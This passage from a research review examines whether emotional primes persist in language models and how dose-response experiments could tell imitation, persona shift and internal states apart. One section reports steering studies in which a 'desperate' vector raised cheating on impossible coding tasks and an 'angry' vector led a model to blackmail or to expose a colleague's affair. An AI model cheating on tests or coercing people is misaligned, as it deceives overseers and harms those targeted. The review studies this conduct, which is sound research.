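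Ko and Geiping measured text, not emotion or activations, but their result suggests that an anxious tone at turn 20 may come from the model's own habits rather than from the prime at turn 1. Gemma's breakdown under rejection may also come partly from such habits. *Don't Get Too Excited* found that some open models keep a much steadier emotional tone than others in long simulated dialogues. An experiment on persistence therefore needs a control conversation of the same length, with the same model and a neutral prime, rather than a baseline score taken before the conversation began.

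### Fifteen rounds of sad news

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models have Chain-of-Affective*, looked for organised emotional change over time in eight model families (GPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi). In one experiment, models read sad news for 15 rounds. According to PaperAgent's digest of the study, *Do LLMs Have Emotional Chains?*, their scores on a depression questionnaire rose steadily until about round 8, stayed high until about round 11 and then fell. Scores on a stress questionnaire followed much the same course. Sadness increased, but aggression, fear and shame did not.

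Re-reading and feedback easily explain the rise, because every round can add sad text to the context. The fall is harder to explain, since a model with 14 sad stories in its context should look at least as sad as one with eight. PaperAgent interprets the fall as emotional numbness rather than recovery. A questionnaire cannot distinguish the two, and the cause may be more mundane. As a conversation gets longer, a model may start to treat the news as material to process, or answer the familiar questions more routinely. Fifteen rounds of neutral news with the same questionnaires would show how much of the fall comes from repetition.

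In another experiment, models chose headlines for ten rounds. Only 20 per cent of the headlines offered were negative, but they received more than half of the choices. PaperAgent describes a loop in which bad news worsens the model's mood and a worse mood leads it to choose more bad news. This resembles feedback, except that the model reads the news it chose instead of its own words. The preference could also come more simply from human writing, which often discusses people's habit of clicking on bad news.

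In the same study, scores for translation, summarising and question answering changed by no more than about 1 per cent after the emotional material, while scores for continuing a story rose by 16 to 86 per cent. Emotional text can shape a story directly, so the gain does not require a lasting mood.

### A mood stored outside the model

By contrast, *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (Subaharan, 2026) describes a system that carries a variable representing emotional state from turn to turn. The variable is stored outside the network, in the software around a small Qwen model (7 billion parameters). After every turn, a program uses a word list to estimate the emotional tone of the exchange, the software updates the variable, and a line in the next prompt specifies the pleasantness, arousal and dominance the model should have.

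Two equations govern the update:

velocity(t+1) = μ × velocity(t) + (1 − μ) × (signal(t) − state(t))

state(t+1) = state(t) + velocity(t+1)

The signal is the tone of the latest exchange, and μ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the mood resists change. With μ = 0.8 and a starting mood of 0, two hostile turns with a signal of −1 lower the mood to −0.2 and then to −0.52. If the next turn is friendly, with a signal of +1, the mood rises only to about −0.47. With μ = 0, the mood always equals the latest signal, so it would jump to +1.

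Subaharan ran a scripted 25-turn philosophical conversation five times for each setting. The conversation turned hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. Hysteresis here means the area between the mood's path down and its path back up, so it is zero for a system without memory.

| Setting | Runs in which mood became positive again | Hysteresis |
|---|---|---|
| No stored mood | 0 of 5 | 0 |
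| μ = 0 | 5 of 5, at turn 14 | 4.36 |
| μ = 0.8 | 5 of 5, at turn 14 | 6.85 |
| μ = 0.95 | 0 of 5 | 21.19 |

Without a stored mood, the tone stayed near neutral, so there was little to recover from. With μ = 0.95, the mood was still negative when the conversation ended. At μ = 0, the stored mood reflects only one turn, so most of the apparent memory probably comes from feedback. The model reads a description of its mood and writes to match, and the word-list program then scores what it wrote.

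These curves describe the added variable, not the model's activations. They show that if a model carried a mood between turns, the mood would lag behind events, depend on the order of earlier turns and recover slowly even after the conversation became friendly. A model that re-reads its context could imitate all these patterns, but it could also drop the mood in a single turn.

### Tests that separate the mechanisms

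Some claims about persistence cannot be interpreted because the experiment leaves the emotional text in the context. *The Spite Doesn't Vanish*, a self-published preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, reports that telling a model to calm down does not return its activations to baseline, even when its answer describes it as calm. Its measure, an "inertia ratio", was between 0.77 and 1.12 for every emotion tested in four models. If the emotional prompt was still in the context, we would expect this result because the model re-reads the prompt. The command to calm down is also new text, and any new text changes the activations, so their distance from baseline does not measure how emotional the model is.

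Three changes to a conversation can separate the mechanisms. The first two need only access to the text:

- Delete the prime but keep all the later turns. The network recomputes its activations for the shortened conversation, so this removes re-reading and any carried state, and leaves only feedback.
- Rewrite the model's replies in neutral language, with the same facts and calculations, and keep the prime. This removes feedback.
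- Keep the neutral replies and the prime, but block attention from the final question and answer to the prime. The keys and values for the later turns stay as the network computed them with the prime present, so any effect that survives must come from a carried state.

Deleting the prime cannot detect a carried state in an ordinary model, because it also removes any state the prime produced. The attention test, in which the researcher blocks the model's attention to the prime, requires a model with public weights. Blocking may itself disturb the answer, so the test also needs a control conversation in which the researcher blocks attention to a neutral passage.

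Inserting unrelated turns and measuring the decay adds information about how long an effect lasts. Suppose a researcher gives a model the ambush narrative, lets it react, inserts some turns about spreadsheets and then asks for a tension rating from 0 to 100. She subtracts the rating from a control conversation with a neutral passage. In this invented example, the effect follows the equation

effect(n) = 8 + 12 × (½)^(n/2)

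where n is the number of unrelated turns. Part of the effect never fades, and the rest halves every two turns.

| Unrelated turns (invented numbers) | Full conversation | Prime deleted, replies kept | Prime kept, replies neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 11 | 3 | 8 |
| 6 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 8 |

Deleting the prime removes the 8 points of the effect that stay constant, and using neutral replies removes the part that fades. The fading part therefore comes from the model's own anxious reaction, which has less influence as calmer replies follow it. The constant 8 points depend on the prime, but they could come from re-reading it or from a state the model carries forward. If 2 of those points remained when attention to the prime was blocked, a quarter of the lasting effect would be due to a carried state and the rest to re-reading.

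The two separate effects add up to the total only because the example assumes that the prime and the replies act independently. In a real model, each could strengthen the other, and the separate effects would then not add up to the total.

Stopping early would also mislead her. The effect falls from 20 to 14 points over the first two turns. If she assumed that it would keep falling by 30 per cent every two turns, she would predict about 0.6 points after 20 turns, but the equation gives 8. A short experiment can make an effect look temporary when it will last as long as the prime stays in the context.

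The kind of unrelated turn also matters. Lu and colleagues found that practical requests bring a model back towards the Assistant persona. On the persona-shift account, a few turns of editing or coding should therefore remove most of an anxious prime's effect, while equally long small talk about feelings should preserve it, even if neither mentions the ambush. If the effect came only from re-reading the narrative, the two should differ much less, because the narrative is equally available after both.

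When a conversation outgrows the context window, chat software may drop the oldest turns, which amounts to a crude, accidental version of the deletion test. If the effect of an early prime depended on re-reading, that effect would then end abruptly. If the software instead replaces those turns with a summary that mentions the ambush, the summary acts as a new, shorter prime.

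## Dose-response: does a stronger prime have a stronger effect?

Chat software lowers the dose of a prime when it replaces an ambush narrative with a one-line summary. Researchers can also vary the dose on purpose, by writing milder and stronger versions of a text and checking whether the stronger ones change later answers more. Pharmacologists use the same reasoning to test whether a drug causes an effect. Anderson and Adolphs likewise count scalability among their four criteria for emotion. The best-known test in language models is a study by Coda-Forno and colleagues, published in 2023 and heavily revised in 2024.

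### A little, moderately and very anxious

The revised study screened 12 models (16 counting variants) and kept the six that answered the anxiety questionnaire consistently. Claude-2 failed because its answers to the original and rephrased items hardly correlated (0.11). One version of the open model MPT gave the same answer to every item. The six that passed were GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude-1, Google's text-bison-1 and Falcon-40b-instruct, all now several generations old.

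To vary the dose, the researchers asked for texts about something that made the writer feel "a little anxious", "moderately anxious" or "very anxious". They collected ten of each and added the ten anxious texts they already had, for a total of 40 anxious primes of about 100 words each. The ten neutral primes each stated a fact, for example about chocolate chip cookies, mammoths or two-chamber legislatures.

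After each prime, the models took a test of social bias with 30 items each on age, gender, nationality, race or ethnicity, and economic status. In one item, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a taxi by phone, and the question is who was not comfortable using the phone. The options are the grandfather, the grandson, and that the text does not give enough information.

Coda-Forno and colleagues counted an answer as biased if it named either person, so "the grandson" counted even though it goes against the stereotype. The test therefore measures how readily a model guesses when the text does not contain the answer. A model that picked options at random would be scored as biased two-thirds of the time.

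### The regression

To relate the dose to the answers, the researchers used logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome by adding up contributions to its log-odds. In simplified form, their result is:

log-odds of a biased answer = a + 0.62 × anxious + 0.71 × neutral + 0.08 × score

Here "anxious" and "neutral" are each 1 after a prime of that kind and 0 otherwise, so both are 0 when there is no prime. The score is the model's result on the anxiety questionnaire after the same prime, averaged over ten runs. The full equation also gives each model its own starting point and sensitivity, and includes a term for two models whose training data may have included the benchmark.

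Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of a biased answer change. The last column shows the result of multiplying the odds by each ratio for a hypothetical model that would otherwise give 40 per cent biased answers.

| Term | Coefficient | p | Odds ratio | Biased answers, starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious prime | 0.62 | .004 | 1.86 | 55% |
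| Neutral prime | 0.71 | .001 | 2.03 | 58% |
| One more point of questionnaire score | 0.08 | .02 | 1.08 | 42% |

The size of the third effect depends on the scale of the anxiety score, which Coda-Forno and colleagues do not state for the regression. The scores they report elsewhere, such as 3.09 for GPT-3 after anxious texts, are averages per item on a scale from 1 to 4. If the regression uses the same scale, going from the lowest possible score to the highest multiplies the odds by only 1.27. If it uses the total over all 21 items, a rise of one point per item adds 21 points and multiplies the odds by 5.4. The first reading is more natural because it matches every score in the text, and it implies that the effect of the dose is small.

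An anxious prime also raises the score, so comparing it with a neutral prime means combining the terms. If the anxious text scores one point per item higher, the difference in log-odds is 0.62 − 0.71 + 0.08 = −0.01, which is close to zero. Even the largest possible difference, three points, would multiply the odds by only 1.16. Most of the increase in biased answers therefore came from putting text of any kind before the question. Coda-Forno and colleagues advise against long introductory texts of this kind.

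The neutral texts may have their own effect on this test. Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that asking for a fact prepares the model for tasks that require knowledge. A model that has just supplied a fact may be less likely to answer that it cannot tell. A better control would be the same length but would not show the model confidently answering a factual question.

The researchers also checked whether the anxious primes only changed the answers at random. Among answers that changed after an anxious prime, at least 80 per cent became biased in every model except Claude-1, compared with the 66.7 per cent they expected from random changes. But that figure applies only to a model whose original answers were random. An answer of "not enough information" can change only into a biased one, whereas a biased answer can change into the other biased option or the neutral one. If 60 per cent of a model's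 original answers were neutral, random changes would make 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80 per cent of the changed answers biased. The check is more convincing for Falcon, which gave biased answers to 95 per cent of the items without a prime, because random changes would make only about 53 per cent of its changed answers biased.

### The model's own score as the dose

The dose in this regression is the model's reaction to the prime, as measured by the questionnaire, whereas researchers in a drug trial set the dose themselves. Anything that affects both the questionnaire and the bias test can therefore produce a correlation between them. For example, some texts may disrupt a model's usual way of answering multiple-choice questions more than others, whatever their emotional content. Coda-Forno and colleagues report that the link between score and bias also held among the neutral primes. These primes, which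 include passages about mammoths and chocolate chip cookies, hardly differ in how frightening they are, so the score probably reflects something besides anxiety.

The wording of the request ("a little", "moderately" or "very") would be a cleaner measure of dose, because the researchers chose it, but the subject of the texts changes along with it. Public speaking is the main subject of two of the ten "a little anxious" texts, four of the "moderately anxious" ones and eight of the "very anxious" ones. A stronger dose therefore also brings more stage fright and more worry about other people's judgement. The labels are also unreliable. In one of the "a little anxious" texts, the writer begins by saying that job interviews make them very anxious.

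The questionnaire score correlated positively with biased answers in four of the six models. The exceptions were GPT-4 and Claude-1, which were less than half as biased as the others across the whole benchmark. Both were released after the benchmark, and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 confirms that the benchmark accidentally got into its training data. The same is only suspected for Claude-1. A model that has learned to answer "not enough information" has little room to respond to any dose. Falcon also has little room to respond, because 95 per cent of its answers were biased at the start.

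### Why a graded effect separates nothing

A better experiment might find that biased answers become steadily more common as the prime gets stronger. The text-imitation account would predict this too, because people who write that they are "very anxious" go on to use stronger words than people who write that they are "a little anxious".

The mixture formula makes this precise. Suppose that, of the two invented writers in the discussion of that account, the frightened one has a probability of 0.1 before any prime and the calm one 0.9. Suppose also that each step up in the prime's strength multiplies the odds of the frightened writer by six.

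| Prime (invented numbers) | Probability of the frightened writer | Agrees with "I am tense" | Names the foreigner as the thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.092 |
| Mild | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.128 |
| Moderate | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.176 |
| Strong | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.195 |
| Extreme | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.199 |

Both effects grow with the dose and then level off, but this pattern doesn't require anything in the model to work like an emotion. On the persona-shift account, a stronger text moves the model further from the Assistant, or moves it more often. On the functional-state account, a stronger text raises the internal variable further. Every account therefore predicts a rising curve.

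If a model always gives its most likely answer, the same smooth change would look like a step, with the model rejecting "I am tense" after the mild prime and accepting it after the moderate one.

### Studies that grade the wording

Several newer studies have varied the emotional strength of a prompt, though few of them used anxiety and none used a trauma narrative. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* put sentences such as "I am afraid", "I am very afraid" and "I am extremely afraid" before medical exam questions. All three models were about as accurate as they were without the emotional sentence. As the wording got stronger, accuracy fell slightly in some cases and recovered in others. One extra adverb may be too small a change in dose to affect accuracy. Probing the models' activations at each level would have shown whether they represented the difference.

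Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, rated joy, encouragement, anger and insecurity prompts for intensity from 1 to 10. They report the main results by emotion, not intensity, so the ratings do not provide a dose-response curve. For insecurity, the closest of the four to anxiety, accuracy on factual questions changed by 0.03 per cent or less. GPT-4o mini wrote most of the prompts, answered them and judged the answers, and the study has no significance tests.

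*The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) found a larger effect when it measured how strongly six commercial models endorsed users' premature decisions. Average endorsement was 12.2 in a "cold" condition, 18.6 in a neutral one and 31.5 when the user was distressed. The researchers attribute the effect mainly to emotion and not to the length of the conversation, because the 6.4-point rise from cold to neutral was not statistically significant (p = .083). But that is a third of the total rise, and a p-value just above the usual threshold is poor evidence that the difference is zero. The study also tested only one level of distress, so it cannot show whether more distress would have had more effect. The models could have been trying to comfort an upset user, which would explain the result as well as a change in their own state would.

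Two older studies found curves of other shapes. In *StressPrompt* (2024), people rated 100 prompts for stress from 1 to 10, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct performed best after moderately stressful ones, a pattern known in people as the Yerkes-Dodson law. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) tested models on a game in which maximising points could mean accepting pain or giving up pleasure of a stated intensity. In at least one version of the game, most responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini switched from maximising points to avoiding pain or seeking pleasure once the intensity passed a threshold, though the version could differ by model. Llama 3.1 405B responded somewhat more gradually. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at every intensity.

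Tak and colleagues provide the most useful comparison, because they varied the strength of both a prompt and a steering vector on the same gambling choices in Qwen3-4B. Even when they told the model to pretend to be only mildly afraid, it never gambled. They measured the model's caution by estimating ρ in the formula u(x) = x^ρ, where u(x) is how much the model values x dollars. If ρ is 1, $100 is worth twice as much as $50. If ρ is 0.5, $100 is worth 10 units and $25 is worth 5, so a 50% chance of $100 is worth the same as a sure $25.

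Prompting and steering both lowered ρ. Softer wording in the prompt did not reliably make the drop smaller, whereas ρ changed gradually with steering strength. The transcripts suggest that this is because a model that reasons about how a frightened person would choose can arrive at the rule "avoid gambles", which applies in full or not at all. A trauma narrative doesn't tell the model to pretend, so its effect could still vary with its intensity.

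### Changing only a number

One way to raise the dose without stronger emotional language is to change a single number in the prime. Sofroniew and colleagues did this in several templates. In one, a user writes a cheerful message about having taken Tylenol for back pain, and only the amount changes, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams.

While Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still processing the user's message, the reading for "terrified" was higher for the larger amount. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret this as the model's assessment of the situation.

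The result rules out the simplest form of text imitation, in which emotional words lead to more emotional words. It does not rule out the form described by the mixture formula, because human writing also includes alarmed replies from nurses and relatives to people who have taken too much. The test also has no later task, so it shows that the dose affects the emotion vector but not whether it changes unrelated behaviour.

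An extension could test whether the reading follows danger or the size of the number. The usual daily limit of the drug for adults is 4,000 milligrams, so a reading that follows danger should stay fairly flat below that dose and rise above it. A reading that follows the size of the number should also rise with the number of steps a user has walked. The researcher could then put each message before the same unrelated choice, such as a gamble, and see whether the choice changes at the same point as the reading.

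### The vector as the dose

Researchers can control the dose most directly with steering, because they set its strength. Sofroniew and colleagues varied the strength from −0.1 to +0.1 on seven coding tasks that had no honest solution, including the list-summing task described earlier.

| Vector | Behaviour | As steering rises from −0.1 to +0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Desperate" | Cheating on coding tasks | Rises from about 5% to about 70% |
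| "Calm" | Cheating on coding tasks | Falls from about 65% to about 10% |
| "Angry" | Blackmail | Rises to a peak near +0.025, then falls |

Curves for individual tasks can be much steeper than the average over tasks. On the list-summing task, raising the steering strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.05 to +0.05 increased cheating from 0 to 100 per cent. If each of the seven tasks switched abruptly from never cheating to always cheating at a different strength, the average would still rise in small steps and look gradual. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the effect had the same direction in most tasks, but that starting levels differed. To learn whether the underlying response is graded, researchers need to test each task at many strengths, with many runs at each.

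The fall in blackmail at high levels of "angry" partly reflects what counted as blackmail. At +0.1, the model exposed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage and so did not count. Strong steering away from "calm" produced the same kind of disclosure. Harmful behaviour overall may have kept rising while blackmail fell, so an experiment testing whether an effect reverses at high doses should record what replaces the behaviour that declines.

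A reversal can also mean that the steering has damaged the model. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), trait expression usually rose at low strengths, peaked and then declined, while the coherence of the answers fell sharply throughout. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a strength at which behaviour changes, a "sweet spot" and a strength at which the output collapses. Qwen2.5 models began to insert Chinese words at strengths of 0.03 and above.

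Models also differ in their sensitivity. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, stronger steering shifted decisions further in many small models, such as Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-4-mini, but the Gemma-3 models hardly responded at any strength. Emotional tone is easier to change than decisions. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people's ratings of fear in steered text rose from 0.85 to 4.80 as steering strength increased from 0 to 0.35. Ratings rose for five of the six emotions, all except surprise. But any account would predict that stronger steering toward fear makes text sound more frightened.

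### Steps, saturation and reversal

A **stepwise response** fits the persona-shift account best, provided the model stays in the Assistant role up to some prime strength and then switches to another character. Averages would hide this switch. A medium prime that brought out a frightened character in half of all conversations could give the same average as one that made every conversation moderately anxious. Only the first would make anxious answers cluster in the same conversations, but text imitation can also produce this clustering.

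A functional state can produce abrupt changes in behaviour, as when a mouse switches from freezing to running. The state itself should still vary by degree, so a researcher who found a sudden change in behaviour as the prime got stronger could check whether the probe reading before the answer also jumped. A gradual rise in the reading would fit the functional-state account, whereas a jump in many traits at once would favour a change of persona.

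All three explanations predict that the effect will level off as the prime gets stronger, but they differ on what sets the limit. In the simple mixture, the model cannot agree with "I am tense" more often than the frightened writer does, however strong the prime. Researchers could estimate that limit in advance using forecasts from other developers' models. A result above it would be evidence against accurate imitation, but the model could still be imitating an exaggerated stereotype, as gpt-oss-120B may have done when it conformed far more than people do after someone named the Asch experiment. If the prime shifts the persona, the limit depends on the new character's traits. If it induces a functional state, the limit depends on how far text can shift the internal variable.

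**Reversal** need not be a sign of something emotional, even though people show it. Textbooks describe the Yerkes-Dodson law, and novels are full of characters whom fear first sharpens and then paralyses, so a model could reproduce the curve from its reading. A persona could also reverse if a very distressed message brought out the careful manner that post-training teaches for emergencies. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* that reasoning, safety and agent behaviour in Qwen3-8B did not simply rise or fall with steering strength. They steered inside the network and kept the prompt the same, so stronger wording cannot explain the result. But they took their hypothesis of a decline at emotional extremes from human psychology, and over-steering a model would also produce such a decline.

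### One scale for several tasks

Almost any account can explain a single curve, so a harder test is whether one measure of dose works for many tasks. The rule for the transfer experiment assumed that effects grow in proportion to the anxiety reading. On the functional-state account, each task may instead have its own curve, but a prime's anxiety reading should still determine where it falls on that curve.

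A reversal in the dose-response curve can help distinguish the three accounts. Suppose a model tries more unfamiliar tools as its anxiety reading rises to 4 and fewer beyond that point. If ambush stories, eviction notices and hospital stories all produce the peak at a reading of 4, one internal scale probably governs the behaviour. Text imitation gives no particular reason to expect the peaks to coincide, unless the model groups all three narrators together as frightened people. Under the persona-shift account, the turning point should correspond more consistently to a particular distance from the Assistant persona than to a particular anxiety reading.

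However, measuring anxiety may take more than one number. Sun and colleagues steer three separate dimensions: valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control). An ambush and a biopsy could be equally unpleasant but differ in arousal or dominance. As in a test of screening off, the researcher should choose the dimensions before seeing the behaviour.

Primes have no standard unit of strength, but steering could supply one. Published steering strengths are hard to compare, because some are measured relative to the size of the activations and others are plain multipliers. Within one model, though, a researcher could measure a steering vector's activation after a trauma narrative and find the steering strength that produces the same activation without the narrative. She could then predict the narrative's effect from the effect of steering at that strength. For example, if the narrative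 matched a strength of 0.02, and steering at 0.02 raised cheating by 8 points and lowered gambling by 5, the narrative should change both by roughly the same amounts.

If the narrative changed gambling by 20 points instead, most of its effect would have to come from something other than that vector. If it changed neither, the measured activation may have represented the narrator's state and faded before the task began. The match between the narrative and the added vector can only be approximate, because researchers usually add the vector at every token, while an ordinary text activates it strongly in some places and hardly at all in others.
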